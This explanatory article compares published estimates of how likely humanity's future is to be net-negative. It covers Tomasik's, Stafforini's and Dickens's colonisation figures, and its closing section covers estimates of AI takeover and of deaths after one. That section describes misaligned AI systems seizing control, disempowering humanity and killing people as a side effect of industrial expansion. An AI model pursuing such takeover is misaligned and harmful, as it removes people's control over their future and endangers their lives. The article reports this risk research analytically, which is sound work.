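# How likely is a future not worth living? Researchers' estimates compared

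## What does it mean for humanity's future to be not worth living?

Humanity might last for thousands or millions of years and still have a future with more bad than good, so that it would have been better if nobody had lived it. A few researchers have tried to estimate how likely this is. Most of them come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, or from existential-risk studies, the study of threats to humanity's survival and prospects.

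Direct estimates are scarce. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, guessed that over 90% of the longtermists he had raised the matter with had never considered it. (Longtermists are people who give great weight to effects on the far future.) Most figures quoted in this debate are for related outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of human control to AI. Anthis's list of personal probabilities, *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021, last updated in March 2026), is typical. It implies a 25% chance of human extinction before 2100 and a 30% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, leads to the extinction of human society. It has no entry for a civilisation that survives but goes badly on balance.

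Other estimates are too broad because they include futures that are worth living. In a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person said that questions about a future worth "less than maximum potential" call for especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly. Someone could give a high probability in answer to such a question and still expect a very pleasant future.

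### From one life to all lives

A life is not worth living if it contains more bad than good for the one who lives it. For example, Max Daniel said in his talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) that many people think the life of a chicken in a battery cage is so bad that it is better not to bring the chicken into existence.

The phrase "not worth living" becomes ambiguous when applied to the whole future rather than one life. Some people have the average human life in mind, which leaves out nearly all other beings that can feel. Anthony DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, estimates that by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, roughly nine for every human then alive. Most human lives could therefore be good even if the total across all sentient beings is not. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The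 expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are optimistic about the future overall but concede that if one simply extrapolates the present welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals, it is unclear whether anyone should support spreading sentient beings to other planets.

The broader reading counts everyone, including animals and digital minds (computer programs that have experiences), if such minds are possible. Anthis splits the value of the long-term future into population, the number of individuals at each time, and quality, the moral value of each one's existence at that time. The value of the future is the sum of quality over all individuals and all times. If that sum is below zero, the future is net-negative, meaning that the bad in all lives together outweighs the good and an empty world would have been better.

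A third reading counts only suffering. Brian Tomasik, who more or less coined the term "suffering risk", argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that space colonisation will more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. Even if he is right, the future could still contain far more happiness than suffering. The writer Pablo Stafforini noticed this ambiguity when he answered Tomasik's question about whether space colonisation would "cause net suffering". In *My beliefs* (2015), he called it quite unlikely that suffering would outweigh happiness, but wondered whether Tomasik had meant more suffering than before colonisation, which he thought 99% likely. Anyone who quotes an estimate from this literature without checking which meaning its author intended can be wrong by almost the full range of the probability scale.

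### Suffering risks and existential catastrophes

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened so far, a definition close to Daniel's from 2017. The Center on Long-Term Risk now prefers "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, meaning significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, explained in a comment on Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) that the wording changed because a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still get occasional headaches could count as an s-risk under the old one. The wording also affects probability estimates, because under the older one almost any sufficiently enormous future contains an s-risk, so a person could think one nearly certain and still be an optimist.

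An s-risk need not make the future net-negative. David Althaus and Gloor give the clearest example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), where an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy group is about a quadrillion times the present human population, and Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk. But happy individuals still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. If misery and happiness are about equally intense, the event lowers total welfare by one part in ten billion. The total would be negative only if each unhappy life outweighed ten billion happy ones. Althaus and Gloor do not consider the event an existential catastrophe, except in the weak sense that the future would have been even better had those 10²⁵ individuals been happy.

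A future can also be net-negative even if it contains little suffering by historical standards. This would happen if a few million survivors of a ruined civilisation lived miserably for some centuries and then died out.

Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not mean to exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*, a point that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses. Ord distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and dystopia. By dystopia he means a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". This permanence is usually called lock-in, meaning that practically nothing can undo an arrangement of power or values. Since "little or no value" does not require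 negative value, a dystopia in Ord's sense may be net-negative but need not be.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the size of the loss precise. In one of the definitions she considers, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E[V | C] is the expected value given that C happens, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would do. Suppose the future's expected value is 100 and extinction leaves 0, and let α be 90%. An event that lowers the expected value to 5 is then an existential catastrophe, since it destroys 95 of the 100, and so is an event that lowers it to −50. Only the second makes the expected value negative, but an estimate of the probability of "existential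 catastrophe" includes both. Greaves also points out that the benchmark only works if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who already expects the future to have negative value cannot use it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, sets out one common way of adding up welfare, in which anyone who never exists has a wellbeing of 0. By that measure, a future with nobody in it has a value near zero, apart from the suffering of those who die in the extinction. A probability of extinction, however high, is therefore not a probability of a net-negative future. If anything, a higher chance of extinction lowers the chance of a net-negative future, because an extinct humanity can't go on to have a terrible one.

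Sentient beings may still exist after human extinction. Aird mentions that an AI might wipe out humanity and then run huge numbers of detailed simulations with sentient beings in them. Human survival doesn't guarantee a good future either. The Forethought researchers imagine an AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of nearly no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* around much as people keep giant pandas.

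### One small world, read five ways

A made-up example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a future has 10 billion people and 100 billion other sentient beings, some of them farmed animals and some simple digital minds. Each person's life contains 10 units of good and 4 of bad, while each of the other lives contains 1 unit of good and 2 of bad. The people contribute +60 billion units and the others −100 billion, for a total of −40 billion. If each of the other lives had 1.5 units of good instead of 1, the total would be +10 billion.

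| Reading | Original world | Slightly improved world |
|---|---|---|
| Average human life | Worth living (+6) | Worth living (+6) |
| Balance over all lives | Net-negative (−40 billion) | Positive (+10 billion) |
| Suffering only, against an empty world | Bad (240 billion units) | Equally bad (240 billion units) |
| S-risk | No: the scale is not new | No |
| Existential catastrophe | If the arrangement is permanent | If the arrangement is permanent |

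The people in the original world might not know that anything is wrong. Ord classes this as a desired dystopia, and one of his examples is a world that forever fails to recognise some key form of harm.

### Where zero lies

All of these sums depend on where the zero point is set, meaning the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither better nor worse for the person living it than no life at all. Suppose 10 billion people lead lives that average 5 on a ten-point scale. The total is +10 billion if a neutral life scores 4, and −10 billion if it scores 6. Two forecasters who use these different zero points could agree on every fact about this world, and agree that it has an 80% chance of coming about, yet one would count the whole 80% as "net-negative" and the other would count none of it. Their probabilities of a net-negative future are comparable only if they use the same zero point.

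The problem is worst for bland futures. Anthis describes an AI that fills the universe with minds whose lives contain very little good ("muzak and potatoes") and very little bad (mainly boredom). With that many minds, a tiny shift in the zero point changes the total value from hugely positive to hugely negative, or the reverse.

People's own reports do not settle whether a life is worth living. Many people in dire circumstances say they would rather live than die, or would rather have lived than never have been born. Anthis notes that this could be evidence of value that moral theories miss, or a bias from the fear of death. Researchers cannot ask chickens or digital minds the same question.

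Greaves avoids the difficulty because her definition only compares differences in value, so it doesn't need a non-arbitrary zero point. Calling a future net-negative does require one, along with a decision about what counts as "nothing". The baseline could be an empty world or a world without humans, where there would still be wild animals. If most wild animals have bad lives and civilisation reduces their number, the future could be net-negative and still better than the one that would follow human extinction.

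The zero point is different from the exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor think estimates of the ratio between happiness and suffering are meaningless without a stated exchange rate. Their own rate gives extreme happiness and extreme suffering about equal weight, which many people would dispute.

### What kind of probability this is

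The published numbers are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something, since there are no data on how often civilisations turn out badly. Anthis, for example, keeps a log of his estimates. At the start of 2022, he thought artificial general intelligence had a 50% chance of existing by 2062. He has since moved that year to 2055, 2048, 2036 and, in March 2026, 2032, each time because he had learned something or weighed it differently. Greaves contrasts such beliefs with evidential probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim. She says a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity without any change in the evidence.

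It matters just as much whether an estimate is conditional. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 20% chance, and a net-negative future a 30% chance if takeover happens. Takeover then contributes 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, to the unconditional probability of a net-negative future, and other possible causes add to that. Quoting the 30% without its condition would overstate takeover's contribution fivefold. Real estimates have such conditions too, sometimes in a few words at the end. For example, Stafforini's later 10% for net suffering from space colonisation, in *My beliefs, updated*, applies "if it happens".

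An outcome can be likely given some condition even if the condition doesn't cause it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If the public found out, the expected value of the future would fall sharply given their evidence, but the discovery itself would not have made the future worse. Similarly, a net-negative future may be more likely given a great war partly because the war is a sign of a badly run world. If so, preventing the war would help less than the conditional probability would lead us to expect.

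The chance of a net-negative future is different from the future's expected value. A 90% chance of a future worth −1 and a 10% chance of one worth +100 give an expected value of +9.1, even though the future will very probably be bad. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering in total, but they are less confident that this holds for the median future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios.

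### Four pathways

A net-negative future could come about in several ways, which call for different evidence, and no single fix would prevent them all. DiGiovanni argues, for instance, that getting AI systems to do what humans intend is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

- AI takeover: AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, and what they build for their own purposes, such as workers or simulations, includes minds that suffer.
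- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do great harm or to seize lasting power, and the future then hangs on what they want, which for a permanent dictator could be anything from the best possible world to the worst, as the Forethought researchers observe.
- War: a great war leaves the survivors in permanent misery, or hostile powers carry out threats to create suffering.
- Ordinary human choices: no catastrophe happens, and people go on doing to animals or digital minds, on a much larger scale, what they do now in factory farms.

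## Who has published a number for a net-negative future?

Brian Tomasik, Pablo Stafforini and the effective altruism writer Michael Dickens have each published a probability for something close to a net-negative future. All three were responding to the same statement from Tomasik's table of his own beliefs. It originally read, "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens." Tomasik gave this 72%, Dickens 40% and Stafforini 1%.

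Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, put the three answers in one row of a table and wrote that he knew of no other public predictions of this kind. The next day Tomasik commented that he had worded his statement poorly, and his 72% turned out to be for a different question than the other two figures.

### Tomasik's 72%

Tomasik's figure was 71% when Stafforini copied the table in 2015 and 72% when Dickens used it in 2020. In his essay on future suffering, last updated in July 2019, Tomasik puts it at about 70%. He calls most of the numbers in his table quick, intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions, so these differences are not meaningful.

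The figure covers only total suffering, "ignoring happiness and other positive values", though Tomasik grants in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. He is mostly a negative utilitarian, meaning he cares far more about reducing suffering than creating happiness, so this number largely determines whether he thinks colonisation would be good.

Tomasik compares colonisation from Earth with what would happen without it, which might include aliens settling the same region of space. In one of his examples, colonisation guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering, and colonisation by aliens, or by an AI that has displaced human values, causes 1 unit. If human values have an even chance of staying in control, colonisation from Earth causes 0.75 units on average. It therefore reduces suffering only if aliens had a more than 75% chance of coming otherwise, which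 he finds hard to believe.

If that chance were 80%, colonisation from Earth would prevent more suffering than it caused, and Tomasik's statement would be false. But the colonised region could still contain far more misery than happiness.

### Stafforini's 1%, later 10%

To avoid being influenced by Tomasik's answers, Stafforini copied the table into a spreadsheet, deleted the column of answers, sorted the rows alphabetically and looked at Tomasik's numbers only after recording his own. He then left his answers as they were, though he was "puzzled" by Tomasik's figure for space colonisation.

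The 1% is the chance that suffering outweighs happiness. Stafforini is a classical utilitarian, meaning he adds up happiness and suffering and gives equal intensities equal weight, so this was the natural reading for him. This reading also matches the definition of a net-negative future, at least if happiness and suffering are all that make a life good or bad. His 99% is the chance that there will be more suffering than before colonisation, which was the other possible meaning.

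Stafforini similarly misread another, much less abstract statement in the same table, which said that by 2100 most people would regard factory farming as "a great evil of the past". He read this as *the* great evil and gave it 10%. When he noticed the mistake, he said his answer to the actual statement would be about 60%.

On 5 September 2020, Stafforini commented under Dickens's essay that he would put very little weight on his 2015 answers. He described many of them as highly unstable and said he no longer endorsed either the 1% or the 99%. His updated list, which gives his beliefs as of November 2020, has 10% for the colonisation statement. He does not explain the increase from 1%.

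In the new list, Stafforini also rates the "resilience" of each belief, and he rates the 10% "highish". He defines resilience as the likelihood that his credence would change if he thought more about the topic, but he must mean the opposite, since he gives the top rating to his complete certainty that aesthetic value is subjective. So he thought further reflection probably wouldn't move the 10% much, although his previous answer had lasted only five years.

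The updated list keeps the old wording, "net suffering", even though Tomasik had already explained the confusion. Stafforini says his comments from 2015 still largely reflect his thinking, so the 10% is presumably also the probability that suffering outweighs happiness.

### Dickens's 40%

Dickens gave his 40% in a comment under Stafforini's post, about three years before his own essay, so around 2017. When Tomasik asked how he had read the statement, Dickens replied that, like Stafforini, he had taken it to mean happiness minus suffering. The 40% is therefore his estimate of the probability of a net-negative future if colonisation happens.

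By 2020 he no longer entirely agreed with his earlier answers, and he considered Tomasik and Stafforini far more credible than most people on these questions. He mentioned that Stafforini was then ranked 16th on the forecasting website Metaculus.

### How much of the gap comes from the wording?

Tomasik has since changed the statement to say that colonisation "will cause more suffering than it prevents". On 6 September 2020 he also answered the question as Stafforini and Dickens had understood it. He said he might give "slightly lower than 50%" to the chance that colonisation would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them. He started from about 50% because he thought it unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness.

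This makes a like-for-like comparison possible. The table below takes "slightly lower than 50%" to be 49%.

| Comparison | Tomasik | Stafforini | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Dickens printed it | 72% | 1% | 71 points | 72 to 1 |
| Both on happiness minus suffering | 49% | 1% | 48 points | 49 to 1 |
| The same, with Stafforini's figure from November 2020 | 49% | 10% | 39 points | about 5 to 1 |

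Clearing up the wording removes 23 of the 71 percentage points between the two estimates, and Stafforini's change of mind, from 1% to 10%, removes another 9. The ratio between the estimates falls from 72 to 49 with the first change and to about 5 with the second. The misunderstanding therefore accounts for less than half of the disagreement on either measure. In late 2020, the two men were still 39 points apart on the same question, with roughly the same moral weights.

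If only suffering is compared, Stafforini becomes the more pessimistic of the two, at 99% to Tomasik's 72%. These figures aren't quite comparable either, because Stafforini compared the future with the time before colonisation, while Tomasik compared it with a future without colonisation.

### From colonisation to the future as a whole

All of these figures assume that colonisation happens, so the overall chance of a net-negative future also depends on how likely colonisation is. The statement "Earth-originating intelligence will colonize the entire galaxy" in Tomasik's table can serve as a stand-in. Tomasik gave it 50%, Dickens 20% and Stafforini 10%, which he raised to 15% in November 2020. Multiplying each person's two figures gives a rough unconditional probability.

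| Whose figures | If colonisation happens | Whole galaxy colonised | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, suffering only | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Tomasik, happiness minus suffering | just under 50% | 50% | just under 25% |
| Dickens | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Stafforini, 2015 | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Stafforini, November 2020 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |

Multiplying by the chance of colonisation makes the disagreement look larger. Tomasik's 36% is 360 times Stafforini's original 0.1%, partly because Tomasik thought it five times as likely that anyone would colonise the galaxy. With Tomasik's figure for happiness minus suffering and Stafforini's newer numbers, the ratio is about 16 to 1.

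These products are rough, mainly because colonising some of space is more likely than colonising the whole galaxy. A civilisation that settled a thousand star systems and stopped would have done the first but not the second. Dickens seems to think the difference matters. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against humanity spreading across the galaxies, and Dickens replied in his essay that he would take the other side, provided civilisation survives long enough. If Dickens put the chance of at least some colonisation at 30%, for example, his product would be 12% instead of 8%.

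The two statements also differ in who does the colonising. "Human-inspired" colonisation presumably excludes an AI that has replaced humanity and pursues its own goals, but such an AI would still be an "Earth-originating intelligence". The multiplication applies the estimate for human-inspired colonisation to all colonisation by Earth-originating intelligence, and nobody in this exchange said whether the same percentage should hold.

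The largest omission is every future in which colonisation does not happen. If N stands for a net-negative future and C for colonisation, then

P(N) = P(N | C) × P(C) + P(N | no C) × P(no C)

and the products in the table cover only the first half of the right-hand side. For Dickens, the missing half concerns 80% of the probability. Much of that is extinction, which leaves few or no lives to be bad, but some of it is a humanity that stays on Earth. If a future without colonisation had a 10% chance of being net-negative, that would add another 8 percentage points and double his total to 16%.

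Another problem with Tomasik's 36% is that it concerns only suffering, so it is not comparable with the other products. The comparable figure is the one just under 25%.

### Dickens's one in three

Dickens's 2020 essay also contains an estimate that does not depend on colonisation. He divided the long-term future into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A "fast" existential catastrophe | 1 in 2 |
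| A long-lived civilisation whose value is "net negative or only weakly net positive" | 1 in 3 |
| Civilisation does something fairly good, but much less than it could | 1 in 6 |
| Civilisation achieves its potential | 1 in 50 |

Dickens's probabilities add up to 102%, and he left them that way to avoid suggesting too much precision. He wrote that he did not expect to be able to predict the long-term future reliably and was giving the numbers for transparency.

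Dickens's one in three covers weakly positive futures as well as net-negative ones, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the probability of a net-negative future. He does not say how he would divide it. An even split would give about 17% to net-negative futures, but he might have had something closer to 5% or 30% in mind. The probability could also be higher than one in three, because some net-negative futures could fall under the first outcome, for instance if an AI destroyed civilisation and then ran large numbers of suffering minds.

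The estimate is gloomier than it first looks, because about half of the total probability goes to a fast catastrophe. The other three outcomes total about 52%, so Dickens gives a 64% chance that civilisation, if it lasts, ends up net-negative or barely positive.

His essay also describes a net-negative future that the colonisation statement does not cover. In this "naively extrapolated future", as he calls it, current trends continue. The population levels off at around 10 billion, poverty disappears and people become somewhat happier. They never settle other planets, and they go on ignoring the welfare of wild animals, whose suffering far exceeds human happiness, so sentient life as a whole experiences more suffering than happiness. Dickens does not consider this the most plausible future, but he suspects that most people would predict something like it if asked about the world a thousand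 years from now.

### Disappointing futures, and a poll of twelve people

Dickens's essay is mainly about what he calls a disappointing future, in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. He argues that such futures are as likely as existential catastrophes to within a factor of ten, and that nobody can reasonably put the probability of a disappointing future below about 5%.

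Some disappointing futures are net-negative, such as the naively extrapolated one. Dickens thinks a galaxy full of humans and wild animals could also be worse than extinction. Other disappointing futures are extremely good, as William Kiely pointed out in a 2021 comment. On a scale where one year in the lives of the billion happiest people on Earth is worth 10⁹, a future worth more than 10³⁰ would be astronomically good, but it would still be disappointing if it were worth less than 1% of the best possible future.

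Because he had found so few published predictions, Dickens ran a poll in a Facebook group called Effective Altruism Polls. Twelve people responded. He asked them for the probability

1. that humanity achieves its long-term potential,
2. that civilisation continues into the long-term future and does not fall into a dystopia, but never achieves its potential, and
3. that the world in the long-term future is better than today's, but less than 1,000 times better.

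| Question | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves potential | 19% | 8% | 23% | 23% |
| Lasts, but never achieves it | 39% | 40% | 35% | 62% |
| Better, but less than 1,000 times | 41% | 40% | 39% | 71% |

The respondents disagreed widely. On every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more. With twelve answers and a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the 39% mean is about 10 points, so a different dozen people from the same group could easily have produced a mean of 25% or 55%. Dickens also warned that the group might be biased and that his questions left a lot of room for interpretation.

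Even a much larger poll with these questions would not have produced a probability of a net-negative future. The second question is the closest to a disappointing future, but it explicitly excludes dystopias, which fall in the remaining 42% with extinction and collapse. Net-negative futures could therefore be in either group, mixed with futures that are merely mediocre or have nobody in them.

The third question is hard to interpret if the world today is already net-negative, as someone who gives a lot of weight to wild animals might believe. If today's world is worth −1, "1,000 times better" has no clear meaning.

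Jim Buhler suggested in a comment that adding s-risks to disappointing futures would give something like the risk of a "negative (or nearly negative) future". It wouldn't, because the total would include the astronomically good futures that Kiely counts as disappointing.

Stefan Schubert mentioned a related survey under the same essay. He and his colleagues had asked people how good the world would be, compared with the present, if humanity survived for a very long time. On a scale where 1 meant much worse than now, 4 about as good and 7 much better, the average answer was 4.48. If someone expects the future to be roughly like the present, their answer doesn't show whether they think it will be worth having, because the question did not cover what they think of the present.

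### What the collections of estimates contain

The obvious place to look for more numbers is a database that Michael Aird started in 2020, when he was at Convergence Analysis. According to CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, it began with a literature review of earlier estimates, which Aird combined with figures he had found elsewhere. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he wrote that people kept citing a single informal survey from 2008, and he wanted them to see how much the estimates differed. He later called it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed before.

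The 20 May 2020 version of Aird (2020) has more than 60 estimates on its main sheet. They cover total risk and the risks from AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. Nearly all are for extinction, existential catastrophe or unrecoverable collapse, and none is for a future with more bad than good.

A few entries estimate the share of the future's expected value that a particular risk destroys. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the loss from failing to align AI at about 10%, and added that he had made the number up. Such a loss could come from futures with no value or negative value, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

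The database also records one refusal to give a number. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chances of a dozen global risks. One was bad global governance in the future, probably the nearest thing on their list to a lasting dystopia. They believed nobody could quantify the probability that it would reach the worst level of impact.

In April 2020, Aird wrote that he would have liked forecasts of dystopia on Metaculus, which then had none. A later version of his database includes Tomasik's 72%, but that figure is for suffering alone. The live version dates from May 2023. Aird cautions that it is often hard to be sure what an estimate refers to or assumes, and that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers. In a 2021 comment, he worried that the database drew more attention to the numbers than to how people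 had phrased them. Dickens's row of 72%, 1% and 40% is an example of this problem.

Anthis's list, partly modelled on Tomasik's and Stafforini's, has no entry for a net-negative future either, as of March 2026. It includes versions of several of their statements, such as those on AI risk becoming a mainstream topic and on wild-animal suffering, but not of the one on space colonisation. In a footnote to his estimate of whether artificial general intelligence will lead to the extinction of human society, Anthis describes the possible outcomes as a spectrum. One of his examples is a working society of digital minds devoted to one human's personal goals, which might be happy or miserable.

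### The estimates side by side

The table lists each published figure with its condition. Only four of the eight are estimates of the chance that suffering outweighs happiness: Tomasik's figure of just under 50%, Stafforini's 1% and 10%, and Dickens's 40%. Stafforini has withdrawn the 1%, and Dickens had partly moved away from his answers by 2020. The most recent of the four dates from November 2020.

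| Who | When | What exactly | Conditional on | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, essay | Last updated July 2019 | More suffering caused than reduced, ignoring happiness | Humans or post-humans colonise space | About 70% |
| Tomasik, table of beliefs | 2015; by September 2020 | More suffering caused than prevented | Human-inspired colonisation of space | 71%; 72% |
| Tomasik, comment under Dickens | September 2020 | More suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them | Human-inspired colonisation of space | Slightly under 50% |
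| Stafforini | 2015 | More suffering than happiness | Human-inspired colonisation of space | 1% (withdrawn) |
| Stafforini | 2015 | More suffering than before colonisation | Human-inspired colonisation of space | 99% (withdrawn) |
| Stafforini | November 2020 | "Net suffering", presumably more suffering than happiness | Human-inspired colonisation of space | 10% |
| Dickens | About 2017 | More suffering than happiness | Human-inspired colonisation of space | 40% |
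| Dickens | September 2020 | Civilisation lasts, but is "net negative or only weakly net positive" | Nothing | 1 in 3 |

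## How likely is AI takeover, and would life after it be worth living?

The figures from Tomasik, Stafforini and Dickens are for human-inspired colonisation, so futures in which AI systems have pushed humanity aside need a separate estimate with two factors:

P(takeover and net-negative) = P(takeover) × P(net-negative | takeover)

Researchers often publish estimates of how likely AI takeover is, but hardly ever of whether life after it would be worth living. The closest figures concern how many people would die in a takeover, or whether an AI under human control would cause less suffering than one outside human control.

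### The chance of takeover

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential-risk work, surveyed the people who were coming. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. The full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

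The question covers extinction from any cause, so these estimates are not for takeover alone. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and put most of their probability on the side effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The respondents already worked on these risks, which probably makes their estimates higher than other experts' would be.

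The respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of humans were gone. A third counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. The first could put the chance of disempowerment at 25% and still expect many of those futures to be pleasant, while the third could not. The organisers did not ask respondents how good life would be after disempowerment.

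In a comment on the survey results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. That is above the survey's median, even though his estimate covers only AI and a much shorter period than the survey's.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, published a more detailed breakdown in 2023. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

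| Outcome | Christiano's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| AI takeover in total | 22% |
| Additional chance of extinction from other causes, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity spoils its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
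| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. The 46% is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. It isn't the probability of a net-negative future, because it includes extinction, and even the 22% includes futures that may be all right. He wrote that a takeover might not be "an objectively terrible future", although he thought it pretty bad in expectation. One reader asked him for the probability of an s-risk, and another asked how his dystopias divide between something like *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and maximally efficient torture, but his list has no number for either.

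By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried about the near term. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thinks the chance over those three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the risk for the coming year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down.

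He bases this partly on his estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year on the current path. He also thinks no single current method is more likely than not to let people control it. Developers could slow down, but he expects this to have serious drawbacks, because their security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the systems or the techniques in the meantime. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying in September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level".

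Christiano's coin flip is closer to an estimate he gave in 2023, when a reader asked what would happen without any effort to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50%. His 22% allowed for realistic prevention efforts, so the coin flip doesn't show that his estimate has more than doubled. His estimate for a careless world has hardly changed, and the big change is the three-year deadline. The comparison is loose, though, because developers can move at full speed and still do some safety work.

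Christiano defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, either in the transition or soon afterwards if the Earth became hard to live on. Survivors would have lost their self-determination. Many people would call that a disaster in itself, but a person can have no say over the world and still have a life worth living, as most people in history probably did.

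### How many people would survive?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people now alive would die in expectation, and literal human extinction would be about 25% likely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Shlegeris mostly agrees with him.

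The largest part of the estimate comes from industrial expansion. An AI with no reason to keep humans alive would eventually kill them all as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for material. But Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to save them. The AI could have such a preference itself, or other parties, such as aliens it expects to meet, might reward it for sparing humanity.

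Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive of this kind, and about a 20% chance that the motive fails anyway. It could fail because the AI is impatient, because several AIs are racing one another, or because the AI never acts on something it cares about so little. The chance that a small motive exists and works is then 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. He raises this a bit to account for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

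| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Share of people killed, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | A small addition |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% |
| Everything together | About 25% | About 50% |

"50% in expectation" is the average share of people who die across the possible outcomes. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%. Christiano's 2023 estimate is similar. He gave an 11% chance to a takeover that kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI, which is half of his 22% for takeover.

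Others expect far fewer survivors. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all sentient life from Earth. Greenblatt accepts this for an AI with no motive to spare humans, so the disagreement is over how likely such an AI is. He put the chance that the AI would care even a little at 85%, while one reader of his notes put it at 10–15%. The reader argued that anyone who managed to train an AI to care about humans for their own sake would probably also have prevented the takeover.

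Another critic thinks a middling death toll is unlikely because humans would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. This critic expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. The worst outcome on the critic's list includes a tiny number of survivors living in "zoo-like conditions".

### What would the survivors' lives be like?

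By Greenblatt's estimates, there is a 75% chance that some people are still alive after a takeover, and in those cases about 65% of today's population survives on average. He doesn't estimate how many survivors would have lives worth living.

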